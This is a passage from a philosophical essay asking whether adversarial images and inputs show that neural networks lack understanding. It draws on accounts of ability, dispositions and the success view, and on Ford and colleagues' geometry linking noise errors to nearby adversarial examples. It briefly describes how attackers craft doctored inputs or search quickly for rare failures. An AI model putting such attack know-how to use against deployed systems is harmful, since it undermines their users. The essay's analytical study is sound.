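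Other ability accounts also require success over a range of conditions without mentioning hostile ones. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, requires that a person be able to form rational intentions using an explanation "across a range of conceivable conditions". Bengson (2017), in *The Unity of Understanding*, even lists robustness among the core features of understanding, by which he means that understanding goes beyond acquaintance with particular facts or deeds. He cites the common view that a skilled person can cope fluently with a wide range of situations, including quite novel ones. Novel situations need not involve an adversary, since a driver in a foreign city can face many of them without anyone trying to make her crash.

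Someone can also perform resiliently without much understanding. Höhl describes two scientists in *Scientific Understanding*, Amy and Bob, who get an equally good signal from the same laser system. Amy can explain that the mirrors' positions keep the light beams in phase, so that they amplify the signal. Bob knows only that the other positions he tried worked less well. If a saboteur moved the mirrors, Bob might well recover the signal as quickly as Amy by trying positions again. He would still lack Hills's second and fifth abilities, since he can't say why the right positions work.

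Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: Not know-how*, denies that these abilities make understanding a kind of practical skill. She argues that they are the same cognitive abilities found in ordinary knowledge of facts. Even if she is right, the question of which conditions count as a fair test remains, because cognitive abilities also work only in some conditions.

### Wilkenfeld on usable representations

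Daniel Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, says more about which conditions matter. He proposes roughly that a person understands something if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify in small ways to draw useful inferences about the thing or act on it effectively. On his account, the context of the people saying whether she understands determines both which possibilities bear on what she "could" do and what counts as effective.

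In a later paper, *Understanding as Compression*, he uses himself as the example. In most contexts it is true that he understands first-order logic. But if he were competing for a job with a resurrected Alfred Tarski, one of the great logicians, it might be reasonable to say that only Tarski really understands it.

Suppose a zookeeper says that an image classifier understands what pandas look like, and a security engineer, who is thinking about attackers, says that it doesn't. Freeborn's account implies that two identical networks could differ in understanding because people use them for different things. Wilkenfeld's implies that both speakers could be right about a single network, much as "he's tall" can be true of someone among jockeys and false among basketball players. The argument from adversarial inputs could then have a true conclusion when the engineer makes it, without showing that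 the zookeeper is wrong. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, also appeals to context. He defines understanding as the ability to manipulate a representation to satisfy the interests salient in the context, and he doesn't require the representation to be accurate.

*Understanding as Compression* also describes a failure that does seem to reveal a lack of understanding. A fellow student of Wilkenfeld's memorised a whole proof that a system of logic is sound. If he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and some general techniques, and can rebuild the missing steps. Wilkenfeld thinks that understanding, at least for people, consists in this capacity to generate a lot of useful information from a small representation.

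He admits, however, that the logician would be in a similar position if she suddenly forgot the rules of the system. An adversary who could make each of them forget one thing would delete a step of the proof from the student's memory and the rules from the logician's. Both would then fail, so they are equally fragile in the worst case. If they each forgot something at random, the logician would usually recover and the student wouldn't. The difference that Wilkenfeld cares about therefore appears in the average case, as it did with LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

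### Strevens on recognition

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, holds that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it, and that grasping a property means being able to recognise its instances. Most dog owners couldn't define a dog, but they can recognise one, and this is enough for them to follow an explanation of why dogs have a good sense of smell. Adversarial images cause failures of recognition, so they seem to threaten Strevens's account most directly.

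For Strevens, grasp comes in degrees along two dimensions, *accuracy* and *scope*. In the case of dogs, accuracy is how reliably someone can tell them from other things, and scope is the variety of dogs for which she can do so. The standard for scope is lenient, because an instance counts in full if one method of recognising it works in some circumstances. Strevens gives the example of forged art. He may be unable to pick out the fakes in a gallery, but he could recognise any forgery if he watched the forger make it. He will probably never be in a position to do so, but he thinks this is irrelevant because grasp is a matter of recognising things in principle. By the same reasoning, if a network recognises a panda in a clean photograph, that panda counts in full towards its scope, even if the network fails on a doctored photograph of the same animal.

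Adversarial inputs are a bigger problem for accuracy. Strevens says that a sign gives a firm grasp of a property if it is reliable enough in actual and counterfactual circumstances. Suppose a network's sign for pandas is a pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. Many possible pictures then contain the pattern but no panda. The network's defender can't dismiss these pictures as artificial, because Strevens counts merely possible instances, including fake black holes that someone invents to test an instrument.

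But even an unreliable sign can contribute to someone's grasp of a thing. Flamingos are pink because of what they eat, and many young or captive ones are white. Strevens says that knowing about the pink colour still adds a little to someone's grasp of what flamingos are. So a network whose signs fail under attack may still have some grasp, though less than it would with reliable signs. How much less depends on how we count counterfactual circumstances, and Strevens gives no rule for counting them.

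He does require that recognition work "in the wild", by which he means without help from other people. Someone who can identify fossils only when they are labelled doesn't grasp what a trilobite is. The network's defender might reply that if help doesn't count in favour of grasp, sabotage shouldn't count against it. The comparison is only partly convincing. We discount help because the success belongs to the helper, but an attack's success depends on a weakness of the network as well as on the attacker's efforts.

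The ban on help causes a separate problem for image classifiers. Strevens discusses workers whom physicists hired to find proton tracks in photographs from particle accelerators. Many were very good at this despite having no background in physics. He denies that this skill gave them much grasp of protons, because they had no idea how to produce the photographs. A classifier that receives cropped photographs from its engineers seems to be in the same position, even if no adversarial image ever fools it. Connecting it to a camera that it can use unaided might solve this problem.

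Strevens sets another requirement, unrelated to attacks, that whatever enables a thinker to recognise a property must also be what enables her to think about it. He imagines someone who learns that "thrime" names some mathematical property that only 17, 19, 23 and 29 have. She can use the list to identify every thrime, but she can't tell from it what the property is (being a prime between 15 and 30). A very robust classifier could be in the same position if "panda" is only a label it attaches to pictures.

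A defender of the network might compare the noise in a doctored photograph to a missing pair of glasses. Strevens says that people don't lose their grasp of the world when they take off their glasses, turn out the lights or go blind, because they still know how to use a working pair of eyes. However, a person without her glasses usually knows that she can't see well, whereas the network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested labelled a doctored photograph of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A more serious difficulty is that the comparison depends on separating the eyes from the knowledge of how to use them. We could separate the network from a camera in the same way if dirt on the lens caused the error, but the noise in a doctored file is added after the photograph is taken, so there is no faulty lens to separate from the network.

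Adversarial images therefore bear directly on this account, but it treats most of the resulting failures as reducing the degree of understanding. For systems that answer questions in words, adversarial inputs matter more for Hills's account. An irrelevant sentence that stops a system from inferring $p$ from $q$ interferes with one of the abilities she lists, and whether this counts against the system depends on whether the circumstances were of the right sort.

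### Finks, masks and antidotes

Philosophers have met the problem of right circumstances before, in work on *dispositions* such as fragility. On a simple analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. C. B. Martin found a kind of counterexample, and David Lewis gave a vivid version in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). A sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, and if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough. The glass is fragile now, but it wouldn't break if struck. A disposition is *finkish* if the event that would normally trigger it would also remove it.

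Lewis repaired the analysis by adding a condition about the glass's intrinsic properties. Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, such as a certain arrangement of molecules, that would combine with a blow to cause breaking if the glass kept it for long enough. The sorcerer's spell is no longer a counterexample, because it prevents breaking by changing the molecules, and the condition concerns what would happen if they stayed as they were.

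Cases in which the inner make-up stays the same are harder for Lewis. In *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992), Mark Johnston had described a fragile glass cup with packing inside it that keeps it from breaking. The packing *masks* the fragility without removing it. Alexander Bird made the difficulty explicit in *Dispositions and Antidotes* (1998). A person who swallows a deadly poison can survive by taking an antidote, which may leave the poison's chemical structure intact.

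If we define the trigger as swallowing the poison without taking an antidote, we also have to rule out stomach pumping and prompt vomiting, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. A tempting shortcut is to say that the poison kills "in normal conditions".

An attack on an image classifier usually resembles a mask more than a fink, because it doesn't change the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A sophist who changes a student's mind is more like a fink, as is an attacker who corrupts a system that keeps learning from its inputs. In such cases, the understanding may be present before the attack and gone afterwards.

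Understanding may not strictly be an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities reserves the word for powers that relate agents to actions, and notes that understanding a sentence isn't typically an action. This makes little difference to masking, since the dispositions of cups and poisons can be masked too. But it does mean that we can't explain every failure the way we explain a person's inaction. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* points out that someone who refrains from doing something must have been able to do it and chosen not to. A network that labels a panda a gibbon hasn't refrained from anything, so its failure can't be explained that way.

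### Sosa's archer

Ernest Sosa, in *Judgment and Agency* (2015), divides a complete competence into three parts. The *seat* is the underlying skill, the *shape* is the person's condition, and the *situation* is the person's surroundings. Sosa uses the example of a driver, and the other columns of the table apply the division to an archer and an image classifier.

| Part | Driver | Archer | Image classifier |
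|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Driving skill, which she keeps while asleep or drunk | Technique and judgment of distance | The trained weights |
| Shape | Awake, sober and alert | Rested, with steady hands | Working hardware and software |
| Situation | A good surface and enough light | Still air and a visible target | The file that reaches the network |

Understanding seems to belong to the seat of a competence. Strevens's point about glasses and sleep implies this, as does Bengson's remark that understanding is a standing state distinct from its exercises. Someone who understands inflation still understands it while she is asleep.

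Suppose the archer, who rarely misses in still air, releases a good shot and a sudden gust blows it wide. Her skill is intact and she is in good shape, but the situation is unfavorable. Nobody would conclude that she can't shoot. We might even say that she exercised her ability on this shot. The philosopher Carter defends this way of speaking against the view that people exercise an ability only when they succeed.

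If we replace the gust with an adversarial input, the fault lies in the situation, according to the table, because the network's weights are intact, its hardware is working, and an attacker has tampered with the file. Once we restore the original file, the network answers correctly again without further training, just as the archer hits the target once the wind drops. On this view, the noise masks the network's ability to recognise pandas but does not remove it.

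The gust, however, acted on the arrow after it had left the archer's hands, when no archer could have done anything about it, whereas the noise in a doctored photograph has its effect through the network's own processing. A steady breeze seems a closer comparison, because good archers allow for it by aiming to one side, just as people still recognize the panda in the doctored photograph. A novice who misses because she doesn't know how to allow for the breeze has shown the limits of her skill.

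But the doctored panda, unlike a breeze, is selected for a particular network. Suppose someone with a wind machine studies our archer for months and finds a sequence of faint puffs that makes her misjudge her aim and miss every time. Each puff is lighter than breezes she copes with every day, and other archers would hardly notice them. Her misses reveal a flaw in her technique, so the fault is partly in the seat, but it still seems wrong to say that she can't shoot. If that is right, tracing an adversarial failure to a weakness inside the network doesn't prove that the network lacks the ability to recognise pandas.

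The comparison has its own weakness, since we may have less evidence about a network than about the archer. We have watched her shoot well in all kinds of weather, and we know roughly how people aim, so we can rule out the suspicion that she was never really aiming at the target. With a network, we may know only that it did well on test images resembling the ones it learned from, which may not be enough to rule out the corresponding suspicion.

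### Whether a mask can be intrinsic

Can a weakness inside the network still count as a mask? A property is *intrinsic* if any exact duplicate of its owner would also have it. The packing in Johnston's cup is inside the cup but isn't part of it, so a duplicate of the cup alone would break. But if the glass itself contained something that stopped cracks from spreading, we would naturally call it tough, and it would be strange to insist that its own chemistry masked its fragility.

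Sungho Choi has argued, roughly, that intrinsic dispositions can't have intrinsic finks or masks. Randolph Clarke replies in *Intrinsic Finks* (2008) that nobody has made a good case for ruling out intrinsic finks, and Lauren Ashwell defends intrinsic masks as well in *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010).

The same dispute has arisen over human errors. Saul Kripke objected to the idea that what someone means by "plus" depends on how she is disposed to answer sums, because people are disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. Martin and John Heil answered that a person may have a disposition to give the correct sum while something interferes with it. (Linguists draw a related distinction between competence and performance.) In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (2008), Toby Handfield and Bird objected that the interference would often have to come from inside the person, and denied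 that an intrinsic disposition can have an intrinsic mask or fink. If they are right, neither a network's errors nor a person's can easily be excused by appeal to an internal mask.

In some human cases, however, it seems natural to posit an internal mask. A pianist may play a piece beautifully alone but freeze in front of an audience. Her anxiety is internal, but most of us would say that she can play the piece, partly because a therapist could cure the anxiety without teaching her anything about the piano. This suggests a rough test, on which an internal factor counts as a mask if we could remove it without changing whatever produces the successful performances.

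The classifier that added up 1,000 inputs fails this test. The attacker exploited the same weights that gave the correct answer on the original inputs, so there is no separate source of interference to remove. Changing the weights would be more like piano lessons than therapy. Deep networks are harder to judge. If a fault lies in a separate program that prepares the images, engineers may be able to repair that program without changing the trained weights. If they have to retrain the whole network on doctored images, it is much less plausible that the network already had the ability and that it was hidden.

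A defender of the network can also argue, without appealing to masks, that its ability is limited in range. An archer who can hit a target at 50 metres but not at 100 has no hidden ability to hit it at 100, but she can still shoot at 50. Likewise, a network may be able to recognise pandas in ordinary photographs but not in those designed to fool it. Both sides can accept this description, but they still disagree about whether recognising pandas in ordinary photographs is enough for understanding. The usual reply is that it is enough if ordinary photographs are the normal conditions.

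### What counts as normal

"Normal conditions" can be defined circularly in two ways. A defender of the network might call conditions normal whenever nothing stops the ability from showing itself. Every failure then happens in abnormal conditions, and the network can never fail a fair test. A critic might call conditions normal whenever a system that understood would succeed, so that every failure shows a lack of understanding. To avoid this circularity, someone has to set the conditions before deciding whether the system understands.

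The simplest proposal is that conditions are normal if they occur often where the system is used. For a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, attacks are rare and therefore abnormal. But a spam filter receives messages every day from senders trying to get past it. If it fails mostly on their messages, then on this proposal it can't recognise spam, while an exact copy that receives only undisguised spam can. Freeborn's account had the same odd consequence for the identical classifiers at the zoo and on the website.

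Sosa could accept this result for a complete competence, which includes the situation. It is harder to accept for understanding, if understanding belongs with the seat. An archer doesn't forget how to shoot when she moves to a very windy island. We would say that, both before and after the move, she can shoot in still air but not in the island's wind.

We could define normal conditions as those in which the system acquired its ability, but this would excuse too many failures. The definition does have the advantage that normal conditions stay the same when someone moves the system, and it makes most adversarial inputs abnormal. However, it would also make BERT's altered test abnormal. Researchers changed the test so that words such as "not" no longer indicated the correct answer, as they had when BERT was learning, and its performance collapsed. Under this definition we would have to blame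 abnormal conditions for the collapse, when it was good evidence that BERT had never followed the arguments.

The proposal also penalises harder training. Suppose two networks perform equally well on everything and make exactly the same errors on doctored images, but only one was trained on such images. Doctored images would be normal only for that network, so only that network would lack the ability.

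A critic of the network might define normal conditions as those in which competent people succeed. This makes nearly every adversarial input normal by definition, so the standard can't independently support the claim that networks should resist such inputs. The standard also looks arbitrary. If normal conditions were instead those in which some machine succeeds, people would fail fair tests of recognition whenever a picture was too dark for human eyes but not for a sensitive camera.

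The remaining option is that people's interests determine which conditions count. Sosa thinks that people select the shapes and situations that matter for a competence, and Wilkenfeld and Søndergaard give context a similar role. This isn't circular, since a bank can decide that it cares about forged cheques before it knows whether any machine can detect them. But it makes understanding vary with what people care about, so someone who accepts this view can't also use adversarial failures to show, once and for all, that a network doesn't understand.

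We can describe what a system can do without using the word "normal" if we state the conditions. For example, a network might recognise digits in ordinary handwriting but not in handwriting that someone has altered to deceive it. A bank that expects forgers has good reason to reject this network, because it lacks an ability the bank needs. The bank can decide this without settling whether the network understands digits.

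## How many failures an ability to understand can tolerate

Specifying the conditions of a test doesn't settle how often someone has to succeed under them. A good archer sometimes misses in still air, and a competent accountant occasionally adds a column wrongly. If understanding is an ability, it should tolerate some failures too. Whether it tolerates the failures an adversary finds depends partly on whether we judge by how common failures are or treat a single one as decisive.

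### A sufficient proportion of situations

Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020) defends the "success view", on which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Jaster calls this proportion the *modal success rate* and distinguishes it from a *track record*, which covers only the attempts someone has actually made. Someone who has thrown one dart in her life and hit the bull's eye has a perfect track record, but her modal success rate is probably very low.

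An image classifier doesn't obviously intend anything. For abilities that don't involve action, such as hearing or digesting, Jaster replaces the intention with a trigger and asks how often the successful response follows it. For a classifier, the trigger could be a picture of a panda and the successful response would be the label "panda".

Jaster rejects the view that an ability requires only one possible success, because a single success is rarely enough. A worst-case requirement may make the opposite mistake, since a single possible failure is enough to rule the ability out. Jaster also gives successes in all relevant situations equal weight, however close those situations are to the actual one. By the same reasoning, a classifier's error on the doctored panda is one failure among a great many relevant situations, and the image's similarity to the original photograph doesn't make that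 failure count more heavily.

The proportion of successes an ability requires varies with the context, and so does the importance of doing the thing well. Jaster suggests scoring each performance from 0 to 1 and combining the scores to suit our interests. We may care most about a pianist's best performance and a fund manager's average. Jaster thinks we may sometimes care about an emergency doctor's lowest score, because avoiding deaths matters more than producing a few perfect recoveries. So the success view allows something like a worst-case standard. But we apply it to the doctor because her failures can be fatal. That is a reason to demand more of anyone in her job, but it doesn't show that medical ability in general consists in never failing.

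Context also determines which situations are relevant. Jaster's example is Fred, a practised gymnast with a broken arm. He can do a handstand if we set his injury aside, but not if we hold it fixed. We could likewise say that a classifier under attack has a general ability to recognise pandas but can't do so while someone is tampering with its files. This is close to saying that the attack masks the ability.

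A proportion is harder to define for pictures than for darts. If every possible arrangement of coloured pixels counted equally, almost all the pictures would look like static. To get a sensible rate, we have to decide how much each picture counts, and different choices can give very different rates for the same network.

### What "reliably" and "tried" mean for a model

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the philosophy of ability to language models. They propose, roughly, that a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". For example, to find out whether a model can add, we give it many pairs of numbers, each of which is a *query*. The *background conditions* are how we turn each pair into a prompt and how we extract an answer from the model. The model can add if, under some set of background conditions,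 it reliably gives the right answer across the queries whenever adding best explains what it is doing.

"Reliably" here means succeeding across a range of appropriate queries, without a fixed numerical threshold. The threshold depends on the capability. If the capability is harmful, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in even one situation.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test of whether a model tried, so the word doesn't imply that the model has a will. On their test, a model is trying to add if its output changes when the sum changes and stays the same when only irrelevant features of the prompt change. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer, 57, is correct, but it would still have been 57 if she had asked for 24 + 34, so the model wasn't trying to add. Evaluators discard outputs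 that fail the test before they count how often the model succeeds, so the count leaves out lucky successes like this one and also some failures.

Under this analysis, a model can add if there are some background conditions in which it adds reliably. An attacker might make the model answer wrongly by inserting a string of odd characters into the prompt without changing the sum. The string is part of the background conditions, so the model can still add if it does so reliably without the string. An attacker might instead find a pair of numbers that the model always adds wrongly. That failure counts against the model because it concerns the sum itself, but the model may still add reliably across the remaining pairs.

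On a strict reading of the test for trying, a model must ignore every irrelevant change, so one odd string that alters its answer would show that it wasn't trying to add, even when it got the sum right. Harding and Sharadin avoid this result for most attacks by counting only changes that the model could meet where people will actually use it. An attack can therefore matter for a public chatbot but not for a program that only receives questions from a fixed menu. They also present the test as one possible way of applying their analysis, and note that a purely behavioural test can't distinguish real semantic understanding from sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. Their account of capabilities tolerates many adversarial failures, but extending it to understanding would require a further argument.

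Some philosophical work on deep learning distinguishes *reliability*, which is success on further instances of the same task, from *robustness*, which is success on a related task of a new type. A child who can identify cats she has never met is reliable. If she can also pick out cartoon cats, or see that a leopard is a kind of cat, she is robust. Both are signs that she understands what cats are, though they needn't be part of what understanding is. Labelling an adversarially doctored photograph is another instance of the same task, so it seems to test reliability, and a child can be reliable without being infallible. The use of "robust" in such accounts therefore doesn't support a worst-case requirement.

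### A definition with two thresholds

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, put numbers on the tolerated failures. They take the pragmatist position that a concept's meaning lies in its observable consequences, so they offer their test as a definition of understanding and not just as a way to detect it. The definition applies to people and machines alike. It starts with a *domain*, which has four parts:

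- a set of questions $Q$;
- a probability distribution $\Delta_Q$ over those questions;
- a set of answers $A$, which includes "I don't know";
- a scoring function $S$ that gives each answer to each question a score from 0 to 1.

An answer that scores 0 is *ridiculous*. "I don't know" can be a ridiculous answer to "What is 1 + 1?" and an excellent one to a famous unsolved problem. A system that gives the answer $ans(q)$ to question $q$ understands the domain if and only if it meets two conditions:

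$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\Delta_Q}\big[S(q,ans(q))\big]\ \ge\ PG \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{q\sim\Delta_Q}\big(S(q,ans(q))=0\big)\ \le\ RID.$$

$PG$ is a passing grade for the average score, such as 0.7. $RID$ is a limit on the probability of a ridiculous answer, such as 0.001. A student who understands arithmetic could therefore get many questions partly wrong, but she could only rarely give a ridiculous answer, such as naming a fish when asked for 12 + 9. One way to choose the limit is to require a 95% chance of completing a 100-question exam without a ridiculous answer, which gives a limit of about 0.0005.

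Leyton-Brown and Shoham give three reasons not to set the limit at zero, even though it seems natural to think that someone who really understands arithmetic would never give a ridiculous answer. First, no finite number of random questions could distinguish a system that never gives ridiculous answers from one that gives them extremely rarely. Second, we say that other people understand things despite their "idiosyncratic lapses". Third, existing language models gave ridiculous answers often enough to fail even the milder condition, which allows rare ones.

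The third reason is dated, since it concerned the language models of 2024. The first is about what we can find out, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham, as pragmatists, can't easily separate from whether a system understands. Others might think that a system either understands or doesn't, whether or not a test could show it. The appeal to lapses is the most persuasive reason because it doesn't depend on pragmatism. An accountant still understands accounts if she writes down an absurd total once in her career.

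The definition requires some robustness to wording. Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that if a question is in the domain, its natural rephrasings should be too, so that a system can't pass by fitting its answers to particular wordings. But the definition limits only the overall rate of ridiculous answers across the distribution, which includes those rephrasings. Suppose every question has 2,000 equally likely natural wordings, and a system gives a ridiculous answer to exactly one wording of each. Its rate of ridiculous answers is 0.0005, which is below the limit, yet an adversary who can choose the wording can make it fail on every question in the domain.

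A single failure rate also doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in one topic. One system might give ridiculous answers to a thousand unrelated questions, while another gives them to a thousand questions about borrowing in subtraction and to nothing else. Their rates are equal, but the second system seems not to understand borrowing. The definition allows us to treat borrowing as a domain of its own, where the second system would fail badly, but someone has to notice the pattern before the test can reveal it.

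### What random questions can certify

How many questions would it take to show that a system meets the limit? Suppose its true rate of ridiculous answers is $r$. The probability that it gives none in $n$ independent random questions is $(1-r)^n$. To be 95% confident that $r$ is below 0.001, we need $n$ to be large enough that a system with a rate of 0.001 would get through with a probability of at most 5%:

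$$0.999^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995.$$

About 3,000 questions without a ridiculous answer are therefore enough, whether the domain contains ten million questions or ten billion, because the formula doesn't depend on the size of the domain. Using the same calculation, Leyton-Brown and Shoham find that after 1,000 questions with no ridiculous answer, we can be 95% confident only that the rate of ridiculous answers is below about 0.003, and after 10,000, that it is below about 0.0003. People often have to judge the answers, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimate costs $5 to $50 per answer, so a test on that scale can easily cost six figures.

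They suggest that explanations can reduce the number of questions examiners need to ask. Suppose half the questions in a domain are about multiplication, and a system writes out the procedure it uses to multiply. If the procedure is correct, examiners can ask all their questions about the other half. This assumes that the system used the procedure it described and would use it every time. An adversarial input might be exactly the case where it doesn't, so an explanation helps much less against an adversary than against chance.

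Suppose a domain has ten million equally likely questions and a system gives ridiculous answers to 1,000 of them. That rate, 0.0001, is a tenth of the limit, so the system understands the domain if its average score is high enough. On a test of 3,000 random questions, it has about a 74% chance of giving no ridiculous answers. A person who asked it 20 random questions a day would wait about 500 days, on average, to see one, but an attacker with a list of the 1,000 questions could get one every time.

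The attacker may not even need the list. If he asks questions at random, he will need about 10,000 attempts on average to find a ridiculous answer, and with a program that sends ten questions a second, he can make that many in under 17 minutes. Rare failures do little harm to people who stumble on them, but rarity is weak protection against someone who can search quickly and reuse what he finds.

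A defender of the definition can reply that the attacker hasn't shown that the system lacks understanding. He has shown only that the rate of ridiculous answers is above zero, which nobody denied. We can't infer much from his collection about how common such answers are unless we know how many questions he tried. The guarantee from 3,000 questions depends on drawing them independently from the distribution, and an attacker picks his questions because they make the system fail.

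A critic can reply by changing the distribution. $\Delta_Q$ may reflect the importance or difficulty of questions as well as their frequency. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of the questions come from attackers who know the list, and the rest are random. The rate of ridiculous answers becomes $a+0.0001(1-a)$, which passes 0.001 once $a$ is above about 0.0009. If one question in 1,100 comes from such an attacker, the same system no longer counts as understanding the same domain, although its average score has fallen by less than 0.001. So the definition can accommodate adversarial inputs only if someone decides that they belong in the distribution, and it gives no reason to include or exclude them.

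Leyton-Brown and Shoham let critics add to the list of ridiculous answers after a system is in use, and they think it fair to hold builders accountable to tests that nobody foresaw. Freeborn is less generous to critics and wants the terms of the test fixed before anyone uses the system. For Leyton-Brown and Shoham, though, a newly discovered absurdity makes a system fail only if it is common enough, under the chosen distribution, to push the rate of ridiculous answers over the limit.

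### Why rare errors lie close by

For pictures, geometry makes it unlikely that failures like the 1,000 bad questions lie far from anything an ordinary user would submit. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a network makes even occasional errors when random noise covers a picture, we should expect to find errors very close to the original picture.

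The argument is simplest for a classifier with a flat decision boundary, which separates the pictures that get the right label from those that get a wrong one. A picture is a list of $n$ numbers, so we can treat it as a point in $n$ dimensions. Let $d$ be the distance from the original picture to the boundary. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number.

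Only movement straight towards the boundary can carry the picture across it, and movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference. The part of the noise that points straight at the boundary is a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, no matter how many dimensions there are. The error rate $\mu$ is the probability that this amount exceeds $d$:

$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

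where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. If $\sigma=0.1$ and the error rate is 1%, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.33$ and the boundary is about 0.23 away.

The total distance that the noise moves the picture depends on the number of dimensions, $n$. The square of the change to each number averages $\sigma^2$, so the total distance is close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ typically moves it about $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$ units. An error lies only 0.23 units away, about 167 times closer. Ford and colleagues use a smaller picture with 3,072 numbers, where the noise moves the picture about 5.5 units and the error is more than 20 times closer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.23 spread evenly over the larger picture alters each number by about 0.0006,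 which is less than a sixth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

Making errors rarer doesn't push the boundary back very far:

| Error rate in the noise | Distance to the boundary | Typical noise moves the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 39 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 39 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 39 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 39 |

Making errors ten million times rarer would less than triple the distance to the nearest one. Keeping every error at least 39 units away would require an error rate in the noise of less than one in $10^{32{,}000}$.

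### What is left of the division between natural and adversarial

The classifier that added up 1,000 inputs almost never erred under random changes of 0.01 to each input, though chosen changes of that size defeated it. But if the random changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04, it errs about 0.9% of the time. When the boundary is flat, the distance from the input to the boundary determines both how much random noise the classifier can tolerate and how small a chosen change can defeat it, so we can calculate either one from the other.

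This is awkward for anyone who says that understanding requires robustness to natural variation and has nothing to do with adversarial inputs. If she requires an error rate below 1% under noise of a given strength, and the boundary is flat, then no error can lie within 2.33 standard deviations of the original picture. Her requirement on ordinary noise therefore also demands robustness to adversarial changes, though only to a modest degree.

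It is at least as awkward for the critic. Suppose he accepts that a system can understand what pandas look like and still mislabel one very noisy picture in a hundred. With a flat boundary, such a system must also mislabel some picture that looks the same as the original. He can't forgive the first error and treat the second as proof that the system doesn't understand, because any system of this kind that makes the first sort of error is also open to the second. He can still demand far fewer errors in noise, but the table shows that this would gain him little.

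The line between natural and adversarial robustness is less sharp than it looked, at least for noise. But an attacker needs to move the input by only 0.23, while random noise typically moves it by 39.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time and used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most pictures lay close to the line the formula predicts. They concluded that adversarial examples are not surprisingly close, given how the networks perform in noise. Training on noisy pictures and training on adversarial ones each improved both noise robustness and the distance to the nearest error. Noisy training improved the first more and adversarial training improved the second more, so the two kinds of robustness were linked but not the same.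 The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the formula, with errors further away than a flat boundary would put them.

One of their pictures showed a panda. In noise with $\sigma=0.08$, the network labeled it a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" error would be about 0.25 away, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.19. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. The formula was fairly accurate for "poodle" but didn't measure the distance to other wrong labels.

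A network could in principle make errors in noise and still have none near the original picture. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If the error rate in the noise is $\mu$ (and below one half), then at least half of the noisy pictures lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With the numbers above, this distance is again 0.23. But the theorem applies to typical noisy pictures, not to the original. Suppose a network errs only on pictures more than 38.96 units from the original. It would err on about 1% of noisy pictures, and a typical noisy picture would be only about 0.16 from an error, but the original would have no error within 38 units.

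Conversely, a pocket of errors right beside the original picture could be so small that random noise would almost never land in it.

Gaussian noise is also only one kind of natural variation. It changes every pixel independently, whereas fog lightens whole regions together and a new camera angle moves everything at once. A network could handle grainy pictures well and fail in fog, and the formula wouldn't connect those failures to any small change of pixels. Questions in words have no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise to every coordinate, so the derivation applies to them even less directly. The system with 1,000 ridiculous answers might give them to slight rewordings of common questions or to questions that hardly anyone would ask, and we can't tell which from its error rate alone.

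## Thought experiments about luck, look-up tables and hostile surroundings

Epistemologists ask whether a person who got the right answer could easily have got a wrong one. Their best-known example, from a paper by Alvin Goldman (1976), is a driver passing through a district where most of the barns are only painted fronts. She happens to look at one of the few real barns and thinks, "That's a barn." She is right, and her eyesight is fine, but many epistemologists deny that she knows it is a barn, since she would have thought the same about any of the fronts.

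The driver resembles a classifier that labels a clean photograph correctly while doctored ones are in circulation. If her kind of luck rules out understanding as well as knowledge, a network could fail to understand even when it gets everything right.

### The safety condition

The usual explanation of the case is that knowledge requires *safety*, which means that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong. To state this more exactly, let $w_0$ be the actual situation and let $D(w_0,w)$ be the distance between it and another possible situation $w$. Her answer is safe within a radius $r$ if

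$$\text{for every } w \text{ with } D(w_0,w)\le r,\ \text{the answer she would give in } w \text{ is true,}$$

where she uses the same method in each situation. This is a worst-case requirement, because a single false answer within the radius breaks it. If the situations are altered versions of a photograph and $D$ is distance in pixel values, the formula means that the classifier has no adversarial inputs within $r$ of that photograph. Some epistemologists ask only for a true answer in nearly all close situations, and this milder version tolerates a few traps.

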